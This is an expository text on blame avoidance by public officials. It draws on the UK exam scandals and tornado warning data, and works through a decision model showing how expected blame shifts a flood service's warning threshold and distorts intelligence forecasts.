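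| Jump on the bandwagon | Gives up an unpopular position for the popular one | Presentational or policy | Not in its original form |
| Circle the wagons | Gets as many policymakers as possible to share the decision | Agency or policy | Yes, through joint assessments and group decisions |
| "Stop me before I kill again" | Gives up the power to grant popular favours that the politician thinks unwise | Policy | Not in its original form |

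Three of the eight blame-avoidance strategies depend heavily on elected office. A politician who sees opinion turning can jump on the bandwagon by voting with the majority and telling constituents about it. A duty officer has no vote or constituents, and the nearest equivalent is to raise an alert because a neighbouring agency has raised one. A flood service also has little scope to throw good money after bad, because it can ask for temporary barriers but usually can't decide to spend millions on them.

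The "stop me before I kill again" strategy is for politicians who don't trust themselves or their colleagues to resist a popular request. A politician who thinks farm subsidies are wasteful, but would not dare to vote against one, might support a budget rule that prevents the vote. This strategy fits warning agencies less well, because their officials have few favours to hand out. A fixed checklist also removes discretion, but the officer uses it as protection from criticism. Index-linking, which Weaver studied later, is a closer parallel. When a pension rises automatically with prices, politicians don't have to vote each year on how much pensioners will get. Similarly, if an agency ties its alert level to a gauge reading, nobody in the duty room has to decide whether to raise it.

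### Before a failure and after it

Weaver did not distinguish between steps officials take before a failure and those they take afterwards. Hinterleitner and Sager argue that these are different kinds of behaviour and that researchers have confused the subject by treating them as one.

In one model of blame avoidance, an event may go unnoticed or become a public controversy, and a controversy may or may not harm the official, for example through demotion or loss of reputation. Anticipatory blame avoidance makes a controversy less likely and prepares the official in case one occurs. Reactive blame avoidance makes a controversy less likely to have consequences for the official.

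Suppose a forecaster's error has a 20% chance of becoming a controversy, and a controversy has a 50% chance of leading to the head of the service losing their job. The overall risk is 10%. Following an accepted procedure might halve the first probability, and performing well before a parliamentary committee might halve the second. Either would reduce the risk to 5%. Delegation can reduce both probabilities, because fewer people will connect the error with the head of the service, and if they do, the head can blame somebody else.

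Before a failure, officials have to choose which of many possible problems to prepare for, and they can easily be surprised. They also have to weigh avoiding blame against losing credit. Once a controversy begins, they no longer face that trade-off, and Hinterleitner and Sager expect them to use every strategy available. By then it is usually too late for agency and policy strategies, so they rely mainly on presentation, and the public can see them doing it.

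When the harm is great and responsibility is clear, even a skilful defence may not protect an official from blame. Blame is easier to avoid when the public cares less or can't work out who was in charge. Hinterleitner and Sager expect unclear responsibility to be more common in decentralised countries such as Germany, Switzerland and the United States than in the United Kingdom. If a deadly flood comes without warning, the head of a single national warning service is therefore in a weak position, while the head of one of several regional services may be able to blame the others.

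Anticipatory avoidance is much harder to study. A reporter can count a minister's denials, but a quiet decision that prevents a controversy may leave nothing to count. Officials can also take advantage of a complicated structure that someone else built for another purpose. Finding that ministers receive less blame when an independent body makes the decisions therefore doesn't show that they set it up for that reason. A warning may itself be an anticipatory step, since an officer who sends one can't later be blamed for staying silent, and its motive is just as hard to observe.

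### A test on two exam failures

Reactive avoidance is easier to observe. *Fighting Fires in Testing Times* (Hood, Jennings and colleagues, 2007) used two scandals over school-leaving exams to test the prediction that officials retreat in stages. They would first deny that there was a problem, because without a problem there is nothing to blame them for. When they could no longer deny it, they would admit the problem but say that somebody else was responsible or that it was too early to tell. They would accept responsibility only under continued pressure. If they accepted it straight away, a motive other than avoiding blame would better explain their behaviour.

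The Scottish exam scandal began in August 2000. The Scottish Qualifications Authority had recently taken over from two older exam boards and was handling a new qualification on a new computer system. The day before students were due to get their results, it issued a press release claiming that it had delivered the results successfully, then told a press conference that results for 1,200 candidates were missing. Within two weeks, the number with missing or inaccurate results had reached about 16,700.

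The English scandal of 2002 was slower to develop, because every student received a grade. The heads of the exam boards were accused of moving the grade boundaries further than official guidance recommended, perhaps to answer complaints that the exams were getting easier. After regrading, 9,800 candidates got better marks for parts of their courses and 1,945 got a better overall grade. All the corrected marks came from one exam board, OCR.

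Hood and colleagues collected every story about each scandal in six newspapers over about 100 days, 431 in Scotland and 231 in England. They graded the stories on a five-point scale of blame, from even an official's usual opponents being quiet or supportive to even loyal supporters calling for resignations. They multiplied each day's number of stories by the level of blame to get a daily score. They then sorted the responses of ministers and exam bodies into the three stages, with three variants of each, and compared their order with the predicted one.

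The ministers' responses only loosely followed the expected order of retreat. In both countries they announced an inquiry before they denied that there was a problem, when the denial should have come first. But they made a relatively full admission only 14 days into the Scottish controversy and 18 days into the English one. Estelle Morris, the English education minister, resigned 71 days after results day, when ministers had already tried every other kind of response. Officials also sometimes returned to an earlier position. When it emerged that fewer English students were affected than people had feared, they began denying the problem again.

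The study supports the staged retreat as a rough description of ministers, but not of officials at the exam bodies, which resemble a warning agency more closely than ministers do. The Scottish Qualifications Authority mixed reassurance with admissions of responsibility from the start. Its chief executive resigned on the third day, and it admitted both the problem and responsibility on 31 days. OCR did so on five days, and its head stayed in office, partly because the minister had no legal power to dismiss him. The English exam regulator never accepted responsibility. Morris sacked its head on day 45, and he then attacked her in public, which started another round of accusations.

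Hood and colleagues also examined whether the ministers' responses reduced blame. They built a statistical model that predicted each day's blame from the previous day's, and looked for unusual rises or falls after particular responses. In Scotland none of the 11 responses they tested had a detectable effect on the next day's blame. In England seven of 12 did. Blame rose after Morris denied responsibility and refused an independent inquiry, and rose again after she denied interfering and refused to reissue the grades. It fell after the other five, four of which included an apology or some remedy. Her resignation had no detectable effect on the next day's blame.

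These estimates are weaker than they look, because each one rests on a single day and would also pick up any other news about the scandal. Ministers also often did several things at once. On day 39, before one of the largest falls, Morris offered a remedy, denied interfering and blamed the regulator, so the study can't show which of these helped. The finding that inquiries did little to calm the press in the short term has the same problem. Blame fell sharply after day 37, when Morris launched an independent inquiry, but she promised a remedy on the same day.

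Delegation did not protect ministers as expected either. England had more separate bodies for a minister to blame, yet the English minister resigned, while the Scottish education minister moved to the environment post in a reshuffle. Hood and colleagues acknowledge that, with only two cases, the difference might come down to the ministers' personalities. They also suggest that officials may skip denial when a failure is too obvious to deny, as it was when students had no results. If so, an agency that misses a flood will probably skip denial too, while one that raises a false alarm can spend longer arguing that it did nothing wrong.

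Political customs may also affect the sequence. *Confront or concede?* reports interviews in which senior figures in New South Wales and the Netherlands discussed the same imagined failures. The staged retreat was the dominant expectation only in New South Wales, where one side usually governs and the other opposes. In the Netherlands, where parties share power, people had different ideas about how a criticised official should behave. A model of blame avoidance based on British ministers may therefore not predict what a Dutch flood service would do.

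### When avoiding blame does some good

Hood gives examples of useful blame avoidance through presentation, organisation and rules. When two public bodies accuse each other, each has a reason to publish what it knows about the other, and the public may learn how a decision came about. The sacked English regulator's accusations forced ministers to answer questions about their own part in the exam scandal. His accusations may not have been true, since he also had a reputation to protect.

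Defensive reorganisation can help too. After a failure, the head of an agency may hand some decisions to an advisory board to escape future criticism, and the board may make better decisions. Hood argues that such a change can be for both protection and effectiveness, so people are often wrong to ask which one it is for. Massey highlights Hood's point that fear of blame discourages officials from bending rules that protect health and safety or expose corruption. For example, a flood officer who would like to skip the nightly equipment check may still do the check because somebody will look at the log.

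The benefits are clearest when a strategy leaves a record of who decided what. A signed checklist gives investigators a place to start, whereas they may never find out who was responsible for an unsigned joint assessment. Hood counts the failure to identify who was responsible among the costs of blame avoidance, along with procedures that seem to leave no one responsible for anything. Massey notes Hood's broader complaint that blame avoidance often makes the handling of risk inflexible and unintelligent.

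Brendan Boerbaitz, who reviewed Hood's book as a graduate student in public administration, raised a more basic objection. To show that officials are avoiding blame, a researcher must either discover their motives, which is very hard, or infer them from the results, which often have a simpler explanation. Ministers may delegate because experts run a programme better without interference. A flood service may use a checklist because its officers are volunteers, because people make mistakes at night, or because similar towns should get similar warnings.

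Hood's answer is reasonable for judging whether a checklist is good, where the agency's motive hardly matters. The motive matters more for predicting what the agency will do next. An agency that uses a checklist to improve its warnings should revise it when forecasting improves, even if nobody has complained. An agency that uses it to protect itself from blame has a reason to wait for complaints before changing it, and then to add whatever the critics said was missing.

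Hinterleitner and Sager suggest comparing areas of government that carry different risks of blame. If officials design institutions to avoid blame, areas with a higher risk of blame should have more independent bodies and more automatic rules. But the areas that attract the most blame are often the most dangerous, and danger is also a good reason to have experts and strict procedures. Comparing two flood services with similar rivers and forecasts, only one of which has been through a scandal, would better isolate the effect of blame.

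## How expected blame moves the point at which an agency warns

If a scandal makes a flood service's officers afraid of blame, they may start to warn at a lower probability of flooding. Simple algebra shows how far fear of blame should move the warning threshold, and in which direction.

Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of a flood tonight at p. A false alarm would cost society an amount F, which covers lost sleep, overtime and anything else people would have saved if the agency had kept quiet. A miss would cost M, which covers only the damage a warning would have prevented, since the water will ruin some carpets either way. If the agency warns, there is a 1 − p chance that no flood follows, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × F. If it stays silent, the expected cost is p × M. Warning is the better choice when p × M is larger than (1 − p) × F, which rearranges to:

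Warn when p > F / (F + M)

If a miss causes nine times as much loss as a false alarm, the threshold for warning is a probability of 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%. At exactly 10%, the expected loss is 0.9 times the loss from a false alarm, whether or not the agency warns.

Meteorologists have used a version of this rule since at least 1922. Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, apply it to Aesop's shepherd boy. In their example, six villagers each lose an hour's work, worth $10, when they run up the hill, and a wolf would eat three sheep worth $200 each if they stayed away. Responding costs $60 and ignoring a real wolf costs $600, so the boy should shout whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10%. In the terms used above, F is $60 and M is $540 rather than $600, because the villagers lose the hour's work even when the wolf is real. A boy who followed this rule could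 be wrong as often as nine times in ten, but the villagers in the fable stopped coming after two or three false alarms.

An official who cared only about avoiding blame would do the same calculation with blame in place of social cost. The blame ratio is the blame the official expects for a miss divided by the blame expected for a false alarm, and the official's rule is:

Warn when p > 1 / (1 + blame ratio)

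This threshold matches society's if the blame ratio equals M / F, the ratio of the harms. If a miss does nine times as much harm as a false alarm and brings nine times as much blame, a purely selfish official will warn at a probability of 10%, which is also best for everyone else. Heavy blame doesn't distort warnings by itself, because if the public becomes twice as angry about both errors, the blame ratio and the threshold stay the same. Visitors to the German Meteorological Service resented misses more than false alarms, but this doesn't show that blame distorts warnings, because misses usually do more harm. Blame leads to overwarning only when the blame ratio is higher than the ratio of the harms, and to underwarning when it is lower.

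Most officials presumably care about the public as well as their own careers. If a false alarm does 1 unit of harm to the public and brings 1 unit of blame, while a missed disaster does 9 units of harm and brings 49 units of blame, an official who weighs harm and blame equally will warn once the probability of disaster reaches 2 / 60, or about 3%. Any other weighting of the two also gives a threshold between the 10% that is best for the public and the 2% that is best for an official who cares only about blame.

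Hope of credit lowers the threshold for warning, as fear of blame for a miss does. An officer who stays silent before a flood loses the praise that a timely warning would have earned. Correct silence earns no credit, so if a miss brings nine units of blame, a hit brings five units of credit and a false alarm brings one unit of blame, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 14), or about 7%.

### A worked example

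A hypothetical flood service in a very wet region issues a forecast every day for 1,000 days. It puts the chance of a flood at 1% on 600 days, 5% on 250 days, 15% on 100 days and 50% on 50 days. Its forecasts are calibrated, meaning floods happen as often as the probabilities imply. On average, 6 floods occur on the 1% days, 12.5 on the 5% days, 15 on the 15% days and 25 on the 50% days, or 58.5 in all. As before, a false alarm does society 1 unit of harm and a miss does 9.

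| Blame ratio | Warning threshold | Days with a warning | False alarms | Misses | Cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10% | 150 | 110 | 18.5 | 276.5 |
| 49 | 2% | 400 | 347.5 | 6 | 401.5 |
| 4 | 20% | 50 | 25 | 33.5 | 326.5 |

With a threshold of 10%, the service warns on the 15% and 50% days. It issues 110 false alarms and misses 18.5 floods, for a total cost of 110 + (18.5 × 9) = 276.5. No other threshold gives a lower total cost with these forecasts.

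Now suppose officials expect 49 times as much blame for a miss as for a false alarm. Their threshold falls to 2%, so they also warn on the 5% days. They catch another 12.5 floods but issue another 237.5 false alarms, and the cost to society rises by 45%. The officials, however, receive less blame by warning at 2% than at 10%. If a false alarm brings one unit of blame and a miss brings 49, their total falls from 1,016.5 units to 641.5.

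If the blame ratio is 4, perhaps because hoteliers and councils complain loudly about every needless warning, the threshold rises to 20% and the service warns only on the 50% days. It issues 25 false alarms but misses 33.5 floods, more than half the total, and the cost to society is 18% higher than at a 10% threshold. The officials gain again, because their blame falls from 184 units to 159. In this example, blame can cause either overwarning or underwarning, depending on the blame ratio.

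A moderate error in the blame ratio may do no harm. A ratio of 15 gives a threshold of about 6%, but the service never forecasts a probability between 5% and 15%, so it would warn on the same days as before. Real forecasts are spread more evenly, so a small change in the threshold would usually affect a few of them.

### Working back from the threshold

A researcher who knows an agency's warning threshold can work out how much more heavily the agency weighs a miss than a false alarm. An agency that warns at a 2% probability behaves as if a miss were 49 times as bad as a false alarm, because 98 / 2 is 49.

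Keith and Mason's *The Value in Probabilities for Aerodrome Forecasts* describes an experiment in which forecasters at Melbourne airport behaved this way. Airlines use airport forecasts to decide how much fuel a plane should carry in case it can't land. The forecasts gave a yes or no answer on whether visibility or cloud would fall below a set minimum. Forecasters at Melbourne, Sydney and Townsville also recorded their confidence to the nearest 10%. From the hits and false alarms, Keith and Mason estimated that the Melbourne forecasters said yes once they thought the chance of bad weather was about 2%.

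For a flight from Singapore to Melbourne, Qantas put the cost of a false alarm at $1,390 and the cost of a miss at $10,535. A miss therefore cost about 7.6 times as much, and the best threshold was 11.7%. Keith and Mason calculated that forecast errors cost an average of $231 per flight at the forecasters' threshold and would cost $128 at the best one. The forecasters' probabilities were also somewhat too high, but even with those probabilities a threshold of 11.7% would have cut the cost to $135, so most of the avoidable cost came from the choice of threshold.

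Keith and Mason attribute the forecasters' caution to how the forecasters perceived the consequences of a miss. They did not measure whether the forecasters feared blame, and the forecasters may instead have been thinking of a plane arriving in fog without enough fuel to fly elsewhere. The 2% threshold was too cautious for the flight from Singapore but not cautious enough for a short flight from Sydney. The best threshold for the Sydney flight was 0.8%, which implies that a miss cost about 124 times as much as a false alarm.

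Individual forecasters at each of the three locations also differed significantly in how much evidence they needed. Colleagues in the same office presumably face similar critics, so some of the difference probably comes from temperament or from what each forecaster expects the critics to do.

### Moving the threshold and improving the forecast

Signal detection theory treats separately how well a forecaster can tell two situations apart and how much evidence the forecaster needs before acting. McClelland (2011), in *Use of Signal Detection Theory as a Tool for Enhancing Performance*, recommends using it to score intelligence analysts' forecasts.

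To apply the theory to floods, imagine that a forecaster could add up all the evidence for a flood each evening. The total would usually be higher on evenings before a flood than on other evenings, but the two groups' totals would overlap. The forecaster's skill, called d′ ("d prime"), is the distance between the two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations. The warning threshold is the total at which the forecaster decides to warn. Within the overlap, lowering the threshold makes missed floods less likely but false alarms more likely, and raising it does the opposite. To make both errors less likely, the forecaster needs evidence that separates the groups better.

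Suppose the flood service installs better river gauges. It now gives a 50% chance of a flood to 20 of the 250 days that it used to put at 5%, and the other 230 contain only 2.5 floods. It also gives a 50% chance to 25 of the 100 days that it used to put at 15%, and the other 75 contain 2.5 floods. There are still 58.5 floods in total, but if the service warns at 10%, it now issues 47.5 false alarms instead of 110 and misses 11 floods instead of 18.5. The cost to society falls from 276.5 to 146.5.

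| Forecasts | Threshold | Share of floods with a warning | Share of dry days with a warning | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20% | 43% | 3% | 1.8 |
| Original | 10% | 68% | 12% | 1.7 |
| Original | 2% | 90% | 37% | 1.6 |
| Sharper | 10% | 81% | 5% | 2.5 |

With the original forecasts, d′ is nearly the same at all three thresholds. It varies slightly because the days in the example don't follow the smooth bell curves the theory assumes. When the service lowers its threshold, it catches more floods but also warns on more dry days. Better gauges let it catch more floods while warning on fewer dry days.

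Better forecasts also limit the harm blame can cause. With a blame ratio of 49, the service would still warn too often, but the cost to society would be 196.5 instead of 401.5. With a blame ratio of 4, it would warn on exactly the right days. Keith and Mason similarly calculated that choosing the wrong threshold cost the airline most when forecasters' skill was low.

The percentage of correct forecasts is a poor measure of skill because, as McClelland explains, it depends on how common the event is. In the example, a service that never warned would be right on about 94% of days. So would the service with the better gauges, even though it catches 81% of floods. A newspaper that compared the two by this measure would find no difference.

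### Accountability ping-pong

Public criticism is usually about one error at a time. In *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, the psychologists Tetlock and Mellers argue that this leads to "accountability ping-pong". An agency attacked for a miss lowers its threshold for warning. It then issues more false alarms and gets a reputation for crying wolf, so it raises its threshold and accepts a greater risk of another miss. Tetlock and Mellers were writing about American intelligence agencies, which critics blamed for missing the attacks of September 2001 and then for wrongly reporting that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction.

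In the worked example, an agency that did this would move its threshold between 2% and 20%. Over 1,000 days, it would miss 6 floods at 2% and 33.5 at 20%, so each group of critics would see the improvement it had asked for. But the agency would be no better at predicting which days would bring a flood, and either threshold would cost society more than a 10% threshold would.

Tetlock and Mellers illustrate the lost opportunity with two imaginary analysts who try to tell which authoritarian governments are unstable. The analysts are equally skilled, but one fears misses and the other fears false alarms. With better methods, both could detect more unstable governments and raise fewer false alarms without changing their minds about which error is worse. Tetlock and Mellers call their estimate of the possible gain speculative. Nobody knew how accurate the agencies were or how accurate anyone could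 be, and political events may be so hard to predict that there is little room for improvement.

There is good evidence that people adjust their thresholds in this way. In experiments McClelland cites, participants changed how readily they reported a signal when researchers changed the relative penalties for the two errors. He would be surprised if intelligence analysts did not do the same after a public failure, though he offers examples rather than measurements. In May 1987, the crew of the American warship USS Stark did not detect two missiles from an Iraqi jet, and 37 sailors died. In July 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. McClelland suggests that the attack on the Stark made American commanders in the Persian Gulf more willing to risk a false alarm. That is plausible, but two events on different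 ships can't show that anyone's threshold had changed.

*Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings* (Brooks and Correia, 2018) covers U.S. tornado warnings issued from 1986 to 2016. In 2011, forecasters warned of 70% of tornadoes before they touched down. From 2013 to 2016, they did so for only about half. The share of warnings that no tornado followed, which had been about three-quarters, also fell. Skill, measured by d′, was roughly the same before and after the change, so forecasters seem to have raised their threshold for warning.

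Brooks and Correia link the change to calls for fewer false alarms after the tornadoes of spring 2011, particularly the one in Joplin, Missouri. Their data also count against some other explanations. The mix of weak and strong tornadoes hardly changed and accounts for less than a tenth of the drop in advance warnings. The service's warnings of severe thunderstorms, which had not come under the same pressure, changed little or not at all in 2012. In the early 1990s, by contrast, forecasters had become more skilled, most likely because of a new radar system. In the late 1990s, they lowered their threshold for warning and caught more tornadoes without becoming more skilled.

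However, the service also cut the usual length of a tornado warning from 45 to 30 minutes at about the time it raised its threshold, and shorter warnings alone would probably miss more tornadoes. To calculate d′, Brooks and Correia needed to know how often forecasters had rightly decided not to warn. Nobody had recorded this, so they assumed that one in ten of the situations forecasters considered produced a tornado. They say other plausible values would change the numbers but not the pattern. They inferred the motive from the timing, and forecasters may instead have raised the threshold because they thought it would make people take warnings more seriously.

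An agency that is blamed in turn for missed threats and false alarms can also respond by making its forecasts too vague to check. Tetlock and Mellers give an invented example in which analysts write that North Korea will quite likely go on making threats, but that a change of leader raises the possibility of sharp shifts towards either confrontation or conciliation. The analysts could claim to have been right whatever happened. When McClelland searched unclassified US intelligence estimates from several years, he rarely found the standard probability terms that the documents define. He found words such as "could" much more often, although the classified versions may be more precise. When an agency writes like this, nobody can work out its warning threshold or tell whether its forecasts are improving.

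### Where the simple model fails

The formula assumes that every false alarm brings the same blame, but people may be angrier about the twentieth than the first. Suppose the flood service has a blame ratio of 49 and is deciding whether to start warning on the 5% days as well as the riskier ones. This would prevent 12.5 misses, sparing officials 612.5 units of blame, but add 237.5 false alarms. At one unit of blame each, officials would be better off issuing the extra warnings. If the public is so tired of warnings that each extra false alarm brings three units, the total would be 712.5 units, and the service would keep its threshold at 10%. Public impatience can therefore limit overwarning, though not necessarily at the threshold that is best for society.

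False alarms may also make people less likely to respond to later warnings. If so, each one does harm beyond the wasted precautions, and the best threshold is higher than the simple formula suggests. Roulston and Smith modelled this by assuming that people comply less as an agency lowers its threshold. In one version, precautions cost 1% of the loss they would prevent, so the simple formula would have the agency warn at a 1% probability. When users were mildly impatient with false alarms and high-probability forecasts were fairly common, the best threshold was about 30%, and using it cut the expected cost by more than half. When the event was rare and users were very impatient, a higher threshold saved less than 5%, because people responded only to near-certain forecasts and the agency could seldom issue one.

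Roulston and Smith note that the Met Office required a probability of 60% before issuing its early warnings of severe weather. That threshold looks far too high if storms do much more harm than precautions cost, but imperfect compliance might justify it. They acknowledge that researchers know little about how compliance depends on false alarms.

Officials can also be wrong about the blame ratio, as state legislators were wrong about how much their constituents valued disaster prevention. Suppose the flood service believes the ratio is 49 when it is really 9. It will warn at 2% and receive 401.5 units of blame, instead of the 276.5 it would receive by warning at 10%. Officials may take a long time to notice the mistake. At 2%, they constantly get complaints about false alarms but miss only 6 floods in 1,000 days, so they have few chances to learn how people react to a miss. They may also attribute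 the rarity of severe criticism to their own caution.

Finally, the model assumes that critics look only at whether the officer warned and whether a flood occurred. Many do, because of outcome and hindsight bias. But if an inquiry also checked the officer's estimate of the flood risk against an agreed threshold of 10%, an officer who had estimated 5% would have no selfish reason to warn.

Tetlock and Mellers also want critics to judge agencies by their whole record. They propose that intelligence officials begin by persuading politicians of both parties, in private meetings, that judging agencies in hindsight works badly. Analysts would then give numerical probabilities, so that the agency could score large numbers of forecasts and learn which training and methods improve accuracy. Critics who distrusted an estimate could come into the agency and test their own predictions against the analysts',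 under rules both sides had accepted beforehand. Elected politicians, not analysts, would decide how many false alarms to accept to avoid a miss. Tetlock and Mellers doubt that politicians would welcome this responsibility, because few would admit to accepting any chance of missing a radiological attack on an American city. Taken literally, refusing to accept any chance means accepting unlimited false alarms. They also see why an agency might not want to go first, since it could lose credibility by revealing its mistakes or find that prediction markets were more accurate than its analysts.

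## Why a defensible judgment can differ from an accurate one

The threshold formula assumes that forecasters state the probability they believe, and that fear of blame affects only whether they warn. But a forecaster who expects an inquiry can also change the stated probability, make the wording vaguer or choose a method because it will be easy to defend. This can do more harm than a badly chosen threshold. A farmer who thinks the flood service warns too readily can use its probabilities to decide when to move his cattle, but not if fear of blame has distorted the probabilities too.

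Researchers often measure accuracy with the Brier score. They count an event as 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't, square the difference between that number and the stated probability, and average the results over many forecasts. Lower scores are better. A 90% forecast of flooding scores 0.01 if it floods and 0.81 if it doesn't, while a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

### Words that fit any outcome

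In 1951, an American intelligence estimate described a Soviet invasion of Yugoslavia that year as a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, whom many regard as the founder of modern intelligence analysis, asked his colleagues on the board that dealt with such estimates what the phrase meant. *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* (Mandel and Tetlock, 2018) reports that their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. A general who read it as 20% would prepare very differently from one who read it as 80%, yet the board could have defended the phrase whether or not the Soviets invaded. The vagueness was probably not deliberate, since Kent found the answers jolting.

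Vague wording can make a large share of an agency's work impossible to check. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) covers 2,315 forecasts about the Middle East and Africa that one division of Canada's Intelligence Assessment Secretariat made between March 2005 and December 2011, excluding those of the form "if X happens, Y is likely". About 16% used words such as "could" or "might", which were too imprecise to translate into a number. Experts checked the rest against events and could not clearly say whether the forecast event had happened in a further 20% of cases, usually because the analyst had described it too loosely. In all, nobody could score about a third of the forecasts.

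This division took more care than most by putting numerical probabilities in its internal drafts, though not in the reports that ministers and officials received. Mandel later wrote in the Canadian magazine *Policy Options* that the numbers helped analysts remember what their words were supposed to mean.

A reader can detect this kind of protection by asking what would have to happen, and by when, for the forecast to be wrong. In *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, Tetlock and Mellers imagine an expert who thought in 1988 that the Soviet Union would break up within ten years but not within five. It broke up in 1991, so the expert was wrong about the timing, though much closer than most colleagues. An expert who gave no date could have claimed to be right whenever it happened.

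Analysts may write vaguely only because they don't know enough to be precise, but fear of criticism does seem to have kept agencies from measuring their accuracy. Friedman (2025) notes in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* that US intelligence agencies have traditionally resisted collecting systematic data on how often their judgments are right, on the grounds that the data could expose analysts to excessive criticism.

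### Long lists of risks

An agency can also protect itself by naming every risk it can think of. Suppose a flood service covers 40 towns and each evening lists the 30 most at risk. If four towns flood, a random list of 30 would include three of them on average. The service could say afterwards that it had named most of the towns that flooded, but residents would have learned almost nothing from the list. Readers can judge the list by comparing the share of floods it caught with the share of towns it named. Catching 90% of floods by naming 75% of towns is only slightly better than chance, while catching 90% by naming 20% would be impressive.

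If the list gives probabilities, the reader can add them up. Probabilities for outcomes that can't both happen should never total more than 100%. Friedman tested this on officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners, most of them military officers at staff colleges. For example, he asked some participants how likely it was that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others how likely it was that ISIS had killed more. Across 280 such pairs of questions, the average answers added up to 110%, and the total exceeded 100% for 244 pairs.

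The surveys were anonymous, so nobody was going to blame these officials for their answers. If they exaggerated every risk on a list, it may be because people can easily imagine whichever threat they are asked about. Fear of blame could make the exaggeration worse, but it isn't necessarily the cause.

### Probabilities kept near the middle

A forecaster who says 50% will never look badly wrong, but this caution can make forecasts less accurate. For example, a flood service's honest forecasts over 1,000 days might each be 1%, 5%, 15% or 50%. If its forecasters moved each number halfway towards 50% to avoid sounding too sure, 1% would become 25.5% and 5% would become 27.5%.

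| What the service announces | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Its honest probabilities | 0.043 |
| Probabilities moved halfway to 50% | 0.095 |
| The long-run average, 5.85%, every day | 0.055 |
| 50% every day | 0.250 |

The cautious forecasts still rank the days correctly by risk, but they score worse than a forecast that repeats the long-run average every day. A household that sensibly prepares whenever the chance of a flood is above 10% would have to prepare on all 1,000 days if it relied on these forecasts.

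This loss is easier to repair than vagueness. Anyone with the service's record could see that floods followed a forecast of 25.5% only about once in a hundred times, and correct future forecasts to match. But Mandel and Irwin (2021) say in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* that most intelligence organisations don't track their accuracy.

Without a record of a forecaster's past accuracy, an estimate near 50% isn't evidence of timidity. When the officials in Friedman's surveys gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true less than 60% of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, worse than the 0.250 they would have gotten by answering 50% to everything. Friedman calculated that 96% of them would have scored better if they had been less certain about every answer. For these officials, less certain answers would have been more accurate as well as easier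 to defend.

### Agreement with colleagues

The herding that Hood describes can also change a forecast. Tetlock and Mellers compare analysts who converge on a consensus forecast with mutual fund managers, who have been known to copy one another in the belief that "they can't fire all of us".

Agreeing with others can protect people from blame without making their decisions safer. According to *Defensive decision making* (Marx-Fleck, Junker and colleagues, 2021), some financial analysts realised before the 2008 crash that they were holding bad assets. They kept them because everyone else did, and because they would have been blamed for selling if prices had stayed high. Protecting themselves in this way increased the risk to their employers.

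Agreement reduces accuracy when it replaces independent judgment. Suppose five forecasters are each typically wrong by 10 percentage points, and their errors are unrelated. Their high and low errors will partly cancel, so the average of their estimates will typically be wrong by only about 4.5 points. If four of them instead repeat the first forecaster's estimate, the average will still typically be wrong by 10 points. The second group looks more convincing to outsiders because all five agree.

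An inquiry could check whether the forecasters' agreement came from the evidence by asking what each of them wrote down before the meeting. If their estimates were already close, it probably did. If the estimates were far apart and came together without new information, some forecasters may have given way to the others, or they may have heard a good argument, so the meeting notes matter too.

### Adherence to procedure

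Hood classed protocol-following as one of the policy strategies for avoiding blame. In intelligence work, protocols often govern how analysts think. A 2004 law required American intelligence agencies to use "structured analytic techniques", step-by-step methods meant to reduce bias. In one such technique, the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, the analyst draws a grid with the possible explanations across the top and the evidence down the side, then marks how consistent each piece of evidence is with each explanation.

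Mandel and Tetlock point out that the method leaves analysts to decide what "consistent" means. One analyst might ask how likely the evidence would be if the explanation were true, and another how likely the explanation is given the evidence. The two answers can be very different. If a river has burst its banks, the street beside it will almost certainly be wet, but a wet street doesn't make it likely that the river has burst its banks.

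Richards Heuer, who developed the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, doubted that the technique needed testing and said in 2010 that he would rather trust his "common sense judgment". Mandel and Tetlock cite an experiment in which analysts trained in the technique and told to use it were more likely than untrained colleagues to give probabilities that contradicted one another. The experiment shows that an analyst can follow an approved procedure and reason worse than someone who doesn't, though it can't show that the technique does harm in general.

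The official standards also focus more on method than accuracy. Tetlock and Mellers reproduce the eight standards for American analysts from 2007, which include describing sources, expressing uncertainty and considering alternatives. Only the last standard calls for accurate judgments, with the caveat that accuracy is sometimes difficult to establish. Compliance is also hard to verify. The editorial *Judgment and Decision Making Under Uncertainty* describes research by Marcoci and colleagues, who found that individual raters could not apply the standards reliably and that reliable ratings required a group of at least three.

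A completed form is weak evidence that the judgment was good. A better test is whether the agency has ever compared forecasts made with and without the procedure.

### When having to explain a judgment improves it

Fear of having to explain a judgment doesn't always make it worse. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews research on how having to justify themselves affects people's thinking. It concludes that accountability encourages careful, self-critical thought when people learn of it before they form an opinion and don't know what their audience thinks. If they know the audience's view, they tend to move towards it. If they learn only after committing to a position that they must explain it, they look for reasons why they were right.

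If a duty officer knows at the start of a shift that a panel will review the night's decision, but not whether the panel prefers early or late warnings, the officer's best preparation is to consider the case for each. An officer who knows that the head of the service wants early warnings can simply send one. An officer who sent no warning and first hears of the review after a town has flooded will search the night's messages for anything that supported staying silent.

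Public blame tends to come too late to improve the judgment in question, because inquiries begin after a failure, when the officials involved have already committed themselves. An inquiry can still make other officers think harder about the next storm, but only if they can't predict what their critics will want. After several inquiries into missed storms and none into false alarms, they can easily predict that critics will want a warning.

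Most of the evidence on accountability comes from laboratories. *Do the Right Thing* reports a simulated meeting in which staff from several advertising agencies discussed an advertisement. Accountability could lead them to emphasise the information that was acceptable to the people they answered to, rather than the most accurate information. A flood officer who answers to both a minister and the fire service may face similar pressure.

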